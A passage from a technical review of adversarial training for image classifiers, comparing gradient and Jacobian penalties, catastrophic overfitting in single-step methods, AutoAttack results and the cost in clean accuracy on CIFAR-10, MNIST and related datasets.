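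The bend also appears before the collapse, so it can serve as a warning. Teymourian and colleagues measured the angle between two input gradients that single-step training already computes, one before the attack step and one after it. In one run, the two gradients began to diverge at around batch 3,775, but the accuracies under FGSM and PGD did not visibly separate until around batch 3,825.

### Penalties on the bend

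Several penalties try to keep the loss close to linear within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign in 2020 specifically to prevent catastrophic overfitting. It compares the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at a random point η within the budget:

$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)$$

The cosine depends only on the directions of the two gradients, so GradAlign does not care how large they are.

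CURE, a 2019 method from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, penalises the change in the gradient over a short step h in the FGSM direction d:

$$\|\nabla_x L(x+hd)-\nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2$$

CURE, which uses this curvature penalty in place of adversarial training, held up fairly well when Croce and Hein tested it with AutoAttack.

Qin and colleagues (2019) penalised the linearisation error itself. They search for the perturbation δ within the budget at which the loss differs most from its straight-line estimate, and add two terms to the clean loss, each with its own weight:

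$$\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta\cdot g\big| \quad\text{and}\quad |\delta\cdot g|$$

The first term limits how far the loss departs from a straight line, and the second limits the slope in that direction. They correspond to two of the three conditions for robustness that Finlay and Oberman derived, a small linearisation error and a small gradient. This method comes closest in the group to including a gradient-norm penalty.

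ELLE (2024) avoids input gradients in its penalty altogether. It picks two random points within the budget, x_a and x_b, and a random point x_c on the line between them, a fraction t of the way from x_a to x_b:

$$\big(L(x_c)-(1-t)\,L(x_a)-t\,L(x_b)\big)^2$$

If the loss is linear, its value at x_c is the weighted average of its values at the other two points, so the penalty is zero. Ordinary backpropagation can differentiate this expression during training.

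These penalties differ in which kinds of curvature they penalise. In the logistic classifier used earlier as an example, the gradient always points along the same weight vector, so GradAlign is zero even though the loss gets steeper during an attack. CURE and ELLE penalise that steepening. The steepening is harmless to single-step training, because a loss that curves upward has no peak to overshoot. GradAlign therefore avoids penalising some harmless curvature, but it can also miss a large change in the slope if the gradient's direction stays the same.

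### Would a plain gradient-norm penalty work?

The formula for the peak suggests that a plain gradient-norm penalty could make matters worse. If the penalty halves ‖g‖₁ at the clean image but leaves the curvature c unchanged, the distance to the peak also halves. In the example above, the peak would move from 6/255 to 3/255, and the FGSM step would go from nearly maximising the loss to reducing it below its clean value. The penalty helps only if it reduces the curvature at least as much as the slope.

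How the penalty is computed therefore matters. An exact penalty at the clean image alone doesn't discourage curvature, while the finite-difference version, which worked best on Finlay and Oberman's ReLU networks, discourages some. Penalising the gradient at both ends of the FGSM step should also help. In the second-order approximation, the slope falls by cε between the two ends, so the curvature c must be small if both slopes are small.

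Direct evidence is lacking. Teymourian and colleagues compared SORA with 11 other single-step methods, none of which uses a plain gradient-norm penalty. JARN kept single-step training from collapsing under PGD, but it does not directly penalise the gradient's size. The penalised Swin network of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues never collapsed, but it was trained without an attack to overfit.

ZeroGrad, one of the methods in the 2026 comparison, ignores very small gradient entries when it makes the perturbation because their signs are unreliable. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.1% on the PreActResNet-18 but 0% on a wider network, so unreliable signs cannot be the whole explanation.

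### Single-step methods under AutoAttack

Teymourian and colleagues trained each method at 8/255 with one fixed group of settings. The table gives clean accuracy for the PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It also gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for that network, the larger WideResNet-28-10, and a PreActResNet-18 on PathMNIST, a set of small microscope images of tissue.

| Training | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Robust, CIFAR-10 | Robust, CIFAR-10, larger network | Robust, PathMNIST |
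|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 83.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| FGSM with random start | 82.6% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| GradAlign | 82.4% | 42.5% | 43.6% | 0.8% |
| ELLE | 83.7% | 40.6% | 16.9% | 34.6% |
| N-FGSM | 79.1% | 44.0% | 45.3% | 1.9% |
| SORA | 79.9% | 43.8% | 45.0% | 35.5% |
| Two-step PGD | 83.8% | 42.3% | 42.7% | 40.8% |
| Ten-step PGD | 79.4% | 46.2% | 47.2% | 50.7% |

GradAlign greatly improves robust accuracy when the baseline collapses, but has no measurable benefit otherwise. On the PreActResNet-18, FGSM with a random start did not collapse, and GradAlign's robust accuracy differed from it by 0.01 points. On the larger network, FGSM with a random start collapsed to 0%, while GradAlign reached 43.6%. On an ordinary ResNet-18, FGSM with a random start averaged 14.2% with a standard deviation of 20 points, which means that only some runs collapsed, while GradAlign averaged 42.5%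 with hardly any variation.

As with JARN, a large interaction may therefore only reflect a collapse that a simpler method could have prevented. N-FGSM, for instance, has no penalty. It starts from stronger random noise and doesn't clip the perturbation back to the budget. It beats both GradAlign and ELLE on the two CIFAR-10 networks, though with lower clean accuracy.

Another alternative to the penalty is an extra attack step. On the PreActResNet-18, two-step PGD has the same clean accuracy as ELLE and 1.7 points more robust accuracy. Teymourian and colleagues count three forward and three backward passes per batch for two-step PGD. ELLE needs one fewer backward pass but about three times the memory. On this evidence, a second attack step seems the better choice unless the penalty has some other benefit.

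The penalties also need tuning for each dataset. On PathMNIST, Teymourian and colleagues tried five penalty weights for GradAlign, from 0.2 to 1, and accuracy under ten-step PGD never exceeded 8.7%. ELLE did much better on PathMNIST, but raising its weight from 1,000 to 20,000 on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy from 83.7% to 73.5% and accuracy under PGD from 45.1% to 39.5%. Making the loss too close to linear evidently reduces both. ELLE did poorly on the larger network because the penalty reached values as high as 10²⁰, which overflowed the computer's number format and ruined some of the runs.

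SORA deals with the bend by changing the attack instead of penalising the loss. It compares the slope at the end of the FGSM step with the slope at the start. If g′ is the gradient after a step of size α, the second-order approximation puts the peak at

$$\alpha_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha}{1-p^{\top}g'/\|g\|_1}$$

If the slope has halved by the end of the step, for example, the peak is two steps from the starting point. SORA keeps a running average of this ratio from earlier batches, so it needs no extra passes through the network. It replaces the α in the numerator with a small constant for stability, caps the result at twice the budget, and gives every pixel value a random step size between zero and that limit.

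On CIFAR-10 the estimate nearly always hits the cap, so the adaptive part has little effect and the result is about the same as N-FGSM's. On PathMNIST, removing the adaptive step size cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. Teymourian and colleagues describe SORA as the only fast method that performs well everywhere, but this slightly overstates its performance. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, SORA had 14.3% robust accuracy with a WideResNet, compared with 16.6% for N-FGSM.

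The comparison includes another case where PGD overstates robustness. NuAT penalises differences between a network's outputs for clean and perturbed images. On the PreActResNet-18, it had the highest robust accuracy of any single-step method, 45.9%. On the WideResNet-28-10, its accuracy was 29.4% under ten-step PGD but only 7.1% under AutoAttack.

### Adding a Jacobian penalty to multi-step training

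Multi-step training is much less prone to catastrophic overfitting than single-step training, so a penalty needs to offer some other benefit to be worth adding. The way to test for one is to train the same network with and without the penalty and attack both versions with AutoAttack. Few such experiments have been published.

*Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (J-SIGR; Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) combines a Jacobian penalty with a term that shapes the saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influence the prediction. Each term has a weight of 0.5. The paper's adversarially trained baseline uses single-step FGSM and averages the losses on clean and perturbed images, so the comparison cannot show what the penalty would add to multi-step training.

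J-SIGR's training algorithm perturbs the images with Gaussian noise, not an adversarial attack. If the gradient's entries behave like independent normal random numbers, noise of a given size per pixel changes the loss on a CIFAR-10 image by about 1/44 as much as an FGSM step of the same size.

The theory behind J-SIGR also has a problem. Liu and colleagues state that the squared Jacobian norm is an upper bound on the linearised distance to the decision boundary. Taken literally, this means that shrinking the Jacobian would reduce the maximum possible robustness. A defence needs a bound like that of Jakubovitz and Giryes, in which a smaller Jacobian guarantees a greater distance.

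The most relevant experiment is in *Bridging Optimal Transport and Jacobian Regularization by Optimal Trajectory* (Le, Tariq and Woo, 2024). Le and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at 8/255 and added two terms to the adversarial loss. The first is a transport loss, which pulls the class scores of perturbed images towards those of clean ones. It projects both groups of scores in a batch onto a random direction, sorts the two lists, and adds up the differences between entries with the same rank. The experiment used 32 random directions.

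The second term is a Jacobian penalty at the clean image. Hoffman and colleagues use a random direction for this penalty, but Le and colleagues use the transport loss to find the direction in which the perturbed image's scores would have to move to match the clean ones. The penalty then acts mostly on the combination of scores that the attack changed. When they used the penalty without adversarial training, replacing the random direction with this one raised robust accuracy from 20.5% to 22.8%.

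They also added the ordinary, random-direction Jacobian penalty to Sinkhorn adversarial training, an earlier method with a different transport loss. All figures below are for AutoAttack.

| Dataset and base method | Without Jacobian penalty | With Jacobian penalty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, transport loss | 51.97% | 52.57% | +0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, Sinkhorn | 50.73% | 51.15% | +0.42 |
| CIFAR-100, transport loss | 24.35% | 28.36% | +4.01 |
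| CIFAR-100, Sinkhorn | 24.32% | 23.79% | −0.53 |
| Tiny ImageNet, transport loss | 8.72% | 8.91% | +0.19 |

On CIFAR-10, the penalty alone protects over a fifth of the images but adds only 0.6 points to the transport method's robust accuracy. If we take the undefended network's robust accuracy as 0%, the interaction is about −22 points, though this is approximate because the penalty was ten times stronger when used alone. Adversarial training already protected nearly all the images that the penalty could protect.

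The 0.6-point gain is probably not just noise from random seeds. Le and colleagues trained each network three times, and the spread between runs implies a standard error of about 0.08 points for the difference. For the Sinkhorn method, the standard error is about 0.24 points, so its 0.42-point gain could easily be due to chance.

But retuning could account for the whole gain. With the Jacobian penalty unchanged, raising the weight of the transport loss from 64 to 72 increased robust accuracy from 52.41% to 53.04%, as much as the penalty had added. The study has no result for the transport loss alone at the higher weight. Making the Jacobian penalty 5 or 25 times stronger lowered robust accuracy to 52.13% and 52.00% respectively, almost the level without the penalty.

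The CIFAR-100 result is harder to dismiss, because a gain of four points is far outside the noise and clean accuracy also rose slightly. However, the transport loss alone was nearly three points behind TRADES on that dataset, whereas the two were level on CIFAR-10, so the penalty may have fixed a problem with that particular loss. The Sinkhorn method got slightly worse with its version of the penalty, and Le and colleagues say that regularising the Jacobian makes that method converge more slowly. One large gain among five comparisons is a good reason to repeat the experiment with a stronger baseline, but it is not yet enough to expect a four-point gain in general.

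The choice of baseline matters even more when comparing the full method with plain PGD training. On CIFAR-10, the full method reaches 52.57%, 6.8 points above the same study's PGD result of 45.77%. But *ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 51.84% for PGD training on the same architecture, which reduces the lead to 0.7 points. Le and colleagues reported the last epoch without early stopping, which probably explains part of the difference between the two PGD results, since robust accuracy in multi-step training often declines late in the run. Their method is also slower, taking 18.0 minutes per epoch on CIFAR-100 against 12.3 for PGD training.

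### When accuracy does not drop at all

In *Regularized Adversarial Training for Robust CNN Image Classification*, Pham, Ho and Doan (2025) added an input-gradient penalty to adversarial training and found that attacks no longer reduced accuracy on most of their networks. Their objective adds the clean loss, the adversarial loss and the squared length of the input gradient at the perturbed image, all with equal weight. They also tested a version that replaced the gradient penalty with weight decay, a standard penalty on the size of the weights.

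The table shows three of their CIFAR-10 networks. BIM is PGD without the random start, and C&W is the Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Attack | Gradient penalty, ResNet-50 | Gradient penalty, DenseNet-121 | Weight decay, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.38% | 75.00% | 87.81% |
| FGSM | 9.38% | 18.12% | 18.44% |
| PGD | 9.38% | 75.00% | 87.50% |
| BIM | 9.38% | 8.75% | 0.00% |
| C&W | 9.38% | 25.31% | 0.00% |

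The ResNet-50 with the gradient penalty is not robust. Its 9.38% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about what guessing would achieve with ten classes, and a network that gives every image the same label gets the same accuracy with or without an attack. Five of the six architectures ended up this way on CIFAR-10. The same five scored 13.44% on MNIST and at most 0.94% on CIFAR-100.

A penalty that is too strong can cause this. Pham and colleagues suggest that the penalised networks could be used to detect attacks. But the networks' accuracy is identical under every condition, which gives no sign that they respond to attacks.

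The other two networks did learn to classify, but their results under PGD are not credible. PGD and BIM had the same budget and step size, so they should be about equally strong. But BIM reduced the weight-decay network's accuracy to 0%, while PGD barely lowered it. Even FGSM, with a single step, lowered accuracy far more than PGD did with 100. Something must have been wrong with the PGD attack. In the formulas for the training examples, PGD takes just one step of 2/255, and an attack that small would explain at least part of the discrepancy.

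The budget is also unusual, at 0.1 (about 25/255) for all the datasets. That is three times the usual value on CIFAR-10 and a third of the usual value on MNIST. Nearly all the percentages under FGSM, PGD and BIM are multiples of 1/320 (9.375%, for example, is 30 out of 320), which suggests that the attacks were tested on 320 images instead of the full 10,000.

The comparison with standard adversarial training leaves out the gradient-penalty version, so there is no gain to report for that version. The comparison also contradicts the main results in the table above. For the weight-decay ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it lists 91.5% accuracy under C&W, while the table lists 0%. Pham and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, which would have exposed PGD's failure.

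### Are the gradients already small enough?

A penalty can add little if adversarial training has already shrunk the gradients, as it did on ImageNet. Le and colleagues similarly measured gradient sizes on CIFAR-10, for clean images and for images altered by 20 steps of PGD. The gradient sizes below are averages of an ℓ1 measure, in units of 0.0001.

| Training | At clean images | At attacked images | Robust accuracy |
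|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 854 | 4,900 | not given |
| Jacobian penalty alone | 105 | 370 | 20.5% |
| PGD training | 158 | 586 | 45.8% |
| Sinkhorn | 48 | 84 | 50.7% |
| TRADES | 45 | 90 | 52.1% |
| Transport loss and Jacobian penalty | 43 | 75 | 52.6% |

PGD training reduces the gradient at clean images by about 80%, and TRADES reduces it by 95%, which leaves little for a penalty to remove. The method with the Jacobian penalty has gradients only 4% smaller than TRADES at clean images and 17% smaller at attacked ones, and some of that difference may come from its transport loss. This fits the theory, since TRADES already contains a kind of Jacobian penalty when the perturbation budget is small.

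PGD training leaves more room for a penalty to reduce the gradient, but a smaller gradient would not necessarily make the network more robust. The network trained with only a Jacobian penalty has smaller gradients than the PGD-trained one on both clean and attacked images, but less than half its robust accuracy. The average gradient can be small even if the loss is steep at a minority of images, and a low slope at the end of a PGD run does not rule out a steep rise elsewhere within the perturbation budget. The average size of the gradient does not seem to be what limits robustness after multi-step training.

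### What the leading methods use

Researchers still add regularisers to multi-step training, but some of the most successful make the loss less sensitive to changes in the network's weights, rather than to changes in the pixels, as an input-gradient penalty does. One of these, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), first finds perturbed images as usual. It then shifts the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss on those images, computes the training gradient at the shifted weights, and applies the update to the original weights.

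ExGrad, by Ye and colleagues, builds on AWP. At every step, it computes the gradients of the clean loss, the adversarial loss, and the adversarial loss at the shifted weights, all with respect to the weights. It tries a small update along each gradient, measures how much the update increases the correct class's lead on the perturbed images, and chooses the mixture with the largest predicted increase. The three coefficients add up to 1 but can be negative, and a radius R limits how far they can be from 1/3 each. In practice, ExGrad soon starts subtracting the clean gradient in most batches.

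Neither method penalises the input gradient. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they gave these results:

| Training | WideResNet-28-4, AutoAttack | WideResNet-34-10, 20-step PGD | WideResNet-34-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 49.12% | 55.21% | 51.84% |
| AWP | 51.07% | 58.52% | 53.51% |
| ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 51.25% | 58.97% | 53.98% |
| ExGrad, R = 1.0 | 50.71% | 61.77% | 52.65% |

AWP adds 1.7 to 2.0 points under AutoAttack, about three times what the Jacobian penalty added on CIFAR-10. ExGrad adds at most another half point, which is close to the variation between runs. With the larger radius, ExGrad scores more than three points higher than AWP under PGD but almost one point lower under AutoAttack. So ranking defences by PGD alone can give the wrong order, even for current methods with no gradient penalty.

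Larger gains have come from scale. The top RobustBench entry for this budget, at 73.71%, is almost 20 points ahead of ExGrad and uses a much larger network and far more training data. A Jacobian penalty might still add half a point at that scale, or more if it helped a network short of training data, but the recent comparisons do not test this. Teymourian et al. and Ye et al. used AutoAttack but did not include a plain gradient-norm penalty, while Pham et al. included one but did not use AutoAttack.

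## What does the combination cost in clean accuracy?

In most experiments that trained all four models, the combination lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point or less. The accuracy losses from the two defences do not add up in any consistent way. However, most of the defences in these experiments were weak, and weak defences reduce clean accuracy only slightly. Multi-step adversarial training at the usual CIFAR-10 budget lowers it by 8 to 12 points on its own.

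### Do the costs add up?

The first six rows of the table come from Jakubovitz and Giryes. The last four, which include the network's name, come from Finlay and colleagues, who used ℓ2 versions of both defences. The last column shows the result of the interaction formula for clean accuracy. A negative number means the combination lowers clean accuracy by more than the sum of the drops from each defence alone.

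| Experiment | Neither | Adversarial training | Penalty | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Jacobian | 99.08% | 99.03% | 98.44% | 98.00% | −0.39 |
| MNIST, cross-Lipschitz | 99.08% | 99.03% | 98.64% | 98.73% | +0.14 |
| MNIST, input-gradient | 99.08% | 99.03% | 99.25% | 98.88% | −0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, Jacobian | 88.79% | 88.88% | 89.16% | 88.49% | −0.76 |
| CIFAR-100, Jacobian | 59.64% | 60.67% | 59.20% | 60.38% | +0.15 |
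| CIFAR-100, input-gradient | 59.64% | 60.67% | 62.55% | 60.66% | −2.92 |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN | 93.99% | 94.10% | 93.74% | 94.16% | +0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 94.00% | 94.43% | 94.57% | 94.35% | −0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt-34 | 95.93% | 96.42% | 95.72% | 95.87% | −0.34 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNeXt-34 | 78.76% | 78.43% | 78.03% | 78.27% | +0.57 |

The loss of clean accuracy is clearest for the Jacobian penalty on MNIST. Out of 10,000 test images, the undefended network misclassifies 92, the adversarially trained one 97, the penalised one 156 and the combined one 200. If the extra errors from each defence simply added up, the combined network would misclassify 161. Compared with no defence, the combination lowers accuracy by 1.08 percentage points and more than doubles the error rate.

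The same pattern appears in the runs where Jakubovitz and Giryes varied the share of perturbed examples. The combined networks had clean accuracies between 97.87% and 98.07%, and each lost 0.05 to 0.45 points more than the sum of the losses from the two defences used separately. These five comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same undefended network and the same penalised one. The combined network's accuracy fell much further when the penalty was applied to earlier layers with fixed weights after them, to 96.67% with the penalty one layer before the last and 94.50% with it two layers before.

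On CIFAR-10, noise could explain all the interactions. At 89% accuracy, sampling 10,000 test images gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.3 points, and each interaction combines four accuracies. Accuracy also varies between training runs. Hoffman and colleagues reported 95% confidence intervals of ±0.2 to ±0.4 points for five-run averages on a small CIFAR-10 network, so the interval for a single run would be about twice as wide.

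Finlay and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results are more consistent. They trained three networks with ℓ2 defences and the same three with FGSM training and an ℓ1 penalty. In all six cases, the combination lowered clean accuracy by less than the sum of the two separate drops, and by at most 0.1 points more than the more harmful defence alone. One would expect this if the two defences constrain the network in much the same way. The ℓ1 versions lowered accuracy more, with combined drops of up to 2.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 on CIFAR-10.

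The combination can also lower clean accuracy by more than the sum of the two separate drops. For JARN and single-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the separate drops sum to 4.4 points, but the combined drop is 10.2. However, single-step training alone had collapsed, so its small drop doesn't show how much accuracy a working defence would lose.

### Why a penalty can raise clean accuracy

Several defended networks in the table are more accurate than the undefended one. The input-gradient penalty gives the biggest gain, 2.9 points on CIFAR-100. Gradient penalties began as a way to improve accuracy on new images, and they can still do that when a network overfits.

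Hoffman and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network on different amounts of data, with and without a Jacobian penalty:

| Training images per class | No regularisation | Jacobian penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| 3 | 15.5% | 18.3% |
| 10 | 20.5% | 23.7% |
| 30 | 26.6% | 30.0% |
| 5,000 (all) | 76.8% | 75.4% |

The penalty raised clean accuracy by two to three points when data was scarce, but lowered it by 1.4 points with the full CIFAR-10 training set. With the full MNIST training set it made no clear difference (98.9% without and 99.0% with). Hoffman and colleagues reused their MNIST penalty weight on CIFAR-10 without retuning it, so a better weight might have reduced the loss there. They also combined the penalty with FGSM training, but did not publish clean accuracies for the combination.

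A weak baseline can hide how much a defence lowers clean accuracy. Jakubovitz and Giryes's undefended CIFAR-10 network had 88.79% accuracy, about seven points less than Finlay and colleagues' ResNeXt-34. If the baseline overfits, a penalty may improve generalisation enough to offset the accuracy lost by constraining the network. The small drop Jakubovitz and Giryes found when combining the defences might therefore be larger in a better-trained network.

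### Robustness at similar clean accuracy

Jakubovitz and Giryes report results for a range of Jacobian penalty weights, so we can compare the combination with the penalty alone at similar clean accuracy. The last row gives their combination, which used λ = 0.1 on MNIST and λ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10. As before, ρ is a percentage.

| Penalty weight λ | MNIST accuracy | MNIST ρ | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ρ |
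|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.08% | 20.67 | 88.79% | 1.21 |
| 0.01 | 98.97% | 26.34 | 88.76% | 1.80 |
| 0.1 | 98.44% | 34.24 | 89.16% | 2.69 |
| 0.2 | 97.88% | 34.18 | not tested | not tested |
| 0.5 | 96.92% | 33.51 | 89.16% | 3.42 |
| 1 | 95.24% | 33.48 | 87.82% | 4.08 |
| 2 | not tested | not tested | 86.30% | 4.83 |
| 5 | not tested | not tested | 81.46% | 4.60 |
| With adversarial training | 98.00% | 36.29 | 88.49% | 6.03 |

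On CIFAR-10, the combination's accuracy is 88.49%, halfway between the accuracies of the penalty alone at λ = 0.5 and λ = 1. Interpolating between these two settings gives the penalty alone a ρ of about 3.75 at the same accuracy. The combination's ρ is 6.03, about 60% higher, so a stronger penalty cannot explain the gain, although the doubts about DeepFool distances still apply.

Stronger adversarial training might explain it, since Jakubovitz and Giryes's version gave almost no robustness on its own. In Finlay and Oberman's experiments, seven-step adversarial training at a budget of 2/255 gave 93.8% clean accuracy and an average ℓ2 distance of 0.66, while an ℓ2 penalty with λ = 0.1 gave 92.0% and 0.63. Mild adversarial training was slightly better than the penalty on both measures, even though it used ℓ∞ attacks.

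On MNIST, the combination has a small advantage in ρ over the penalty alone at equal accuracy. The penalty alone has a ρ of 34.18 at 97.88% accuracy, and the combination has 36.29 at 98.00%. The five combined networks with different shares of perturbed examples have similar accuracies. All five have a higher ρ than the penalty alone, but two of them by less than 0.3.

Beyond a certain weight, the penalty reduces accuracy without improving robustness. On MNIST, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 lowers accuracy by 3.2 points and slightly lowers ρ. On CIFAR-10, the same happens between λ = 2 and λ = 5, where accuracy falls by 4.8 points. The gaps between class scores probably shrink along with the gradients.

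### Adding the penalty after ordinary training

Jakubovitz and Giryes's two-phase training preserved slightly more accuracy on MNIST than applying the penalty from the start. It classified 9 more test images correctly with the Jacobian penalty, 27 more with the cross-Lipschitz penalty and 19 more with the input-gradient penalty. Jakubovitz and Giryes reported similar results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but gave no figures.

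Their explanation is that the first phase trains the network for accuracy alone, and the second changes it only a little. The gain of 9 images could easily be chance, and the longer training may account for part of the other two gains.

### Why a low cost can mean a weak defence

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TRADES, splits a network's error under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of images that the network misclassifies without an attack. The boundary error is the share of images that it classifies correctly but that are close enough to a decision boundary for an attack to succeed. To lower the total, a defence has to reduce the boundary error by more than it increases the natural error.

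Applying this split to Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks gives the following figures for attacks at 8/255. They are approximate because the attacks used a sample of 1,000 images.

| Training | Natural error | Boundary error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 94.6% | 98.9% |
| ℓ1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.5% | 64.0% | 70.4% |
| ℓ1 penalty, λ = 1 | 9.0% | 49.7% | 58.7% |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 6.2% | 47.7% | 53.9% |
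| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 16.3% | 29.7% | 46.0% |

Adversarial training at 8/255 nearly quadruples the natural error, from 4.36% to 16.33%. The stronger penalty only doubles it, to 9.02%, but removes much less of the boundary error. Adversarial training at 2/255 has a lower natural error than either penalised network and is more robust than both, so the penalty offers a worse trade-off between accuracy and robustness here. Penalties can also produce a high natural error, as the ℓ2 version did with λ = 1, at 20.3%.

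Increasing the training budget from 2/255 to 8/255 raises robust accuracy at 8/255 by 7.9 points and lowers clean accuracy by 10.2 points. It also lowers robust accuracy at 2/255, where the network trained at 8/255 has a total error of 22.9%, of which 16.3 points are natural error. Adding a gradient-norm penalty could also reduce robust accuracy at small test budgets if it causes more new mistakes on clean images than it prevents under attack.

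This makes the small losses of clean accuracy in the four-model experiments less impressive. Finlay and colleagues' combined ResNeXt-34 has a natural error of 4.13%, almost the same as the undefended network's 4.07%. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the combination cuts the boundary error from 49.9% to 8.4%, a large gain for almost no loss of clean accuracy. But at 8/255 the boundary error is still 94.0%. Their adversarial training was too mild to require much change in the network's decisions.

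### Why MNIST hides the cost

MNIST is too easy to reveal a small loss of clean accuracy. Johnson and Rim measured clean accuracies of 99.48% for an undefended network, 99.53% with their regulariser, 99.46% with 40-step adversarial training and 99.43% with three-step training. The best and worst differ by ten test images. Each network makes about 50 mistakes, and that count has a standard error of about seven from the choice of test images alone. Johnson and Rim accordingly called the order inconclusive and suggested that MNIST accuracy may be saturated.

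Their tuning also helped to hide the loss of clean accuracy. With ordinary fixed settings, the regulariser improved robustness but lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points (100 to 200 test images). The loss disappeared after they adjusted the penalty weight at every step, reduced the learning rate during training and chose the best of 25 initialisations on validation images. They did not describe a similar search for the other networks. Their training budget was also fairly small, so even 40-step training was unlikely to reduce accuracy.

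Strong adversarial training also reduces clean accuracy only slightly on MNIST. At the usual budget of 0.3, the network of Mądry and colleagues lost 0.4 points, compared with 7.9 points for their CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. A combination that loses no clean accuracy on MNIST might therefore still lose a lot on photographs.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some loss of accuracy may be inevitable. They found that clean accuracy fell as they trained against stronger attacks, even when the training batches included clean images. According to *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019), their explanation is that the features a network needs for high robustness differ from those it needs for high clean accuracy.

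A numerical version of their theoretical example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two classes, and one strong feature, always +1 or −1, matches the class 95% of the time. Another 10,000 weak features are random, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign identifies the class 99.9% of the time.

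An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 can move that average from +0.03 to −0.03, which reduces the accuracy to 0.1%. The same shift cannot flip the strong feature, so a classifier that relies on it alone keeps 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Robustness therefore lowers clean accuracy by almost five points, and no training method can avoid this, because the attack makes the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other.

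Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that images of different classes are far apart in real datasets, whereas the two classes in the example overlap. For each pair of training images from different classes, they measured the largest difference at any pixel. The smallest value was 0.737 on MNIST and 0.212 (about 54/255) on CIFAR-10. Changing each pixel by up to 8/255 in both images could make them identical only if they were within 16/255 of each other.

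Yang and colleagues then proved that a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. Their classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible image of each class and chooses the closest class. An attack smaller than r leaves the input less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the prediction stays correct.

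The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not that training can find it. Constructing the classifier requires every possible image of each class, and a training set contains only a sample. A new photograph of a cat can be far from every cat photograph in the training set. The measured distances make an unavoidable trade-off unlikely on these datasets, but a trade-off still occurs in practice.

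Yang and colleagues attributed the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy seen in practice to training methods. They compared gradient regularisation with adversarial training and other defences, and found that adversarial training, TRADES and robust self-training (which also learns from unlabelled images) produced the smoothest and most robust networks. All three had large gaps between training and test accuracy, with and without attacks. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed these gaps for TRADES and robust self-training and improved both clean and robust accuracy.

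Hoffman and colleagues' results give little reason to expect a gradient penalty to recover clean accuracy by acting as a regulariser, even if poor generalisation causes much of the loss. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, dropout raised their undefended network's accuracy from 76.8% to 80.7%, while the Jacobian penalty lowered it. Dropout, weight decay and the penalty together gave 78.6%, less than dropout alone. However, these networks were not adversarially trained, and adversarial training may leave more overfitting for a penalty to correct.

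More data and larger networks have since made the trade-off less severe. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the current RobustBench leader, trained with extra synthetic images, has about half the natural error (6.3% against 12.7%) and boundary error (20.0% against 41.5%) of Mądry and colleagues' network. It was also tested against a stronger set of attacks. This supports the view that much of the earlier loss of clean accuracy came from limited data and training methods, although the larger network also contributed to the improvement.

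The defence probably still lowers clean accuracy. The leader is about two points less accurate on clean images than Finlay and colleagues' undefended ResNeXt-34, a much smaller network from 2018 that used no extra data. Measuring the drop properly would require training the leader's architecture on the same images without a defence. Extra data may make a gradient penalty less useful for clean accuracy, since Hoffman and colleagues' penalty helped only when training images were scarce.
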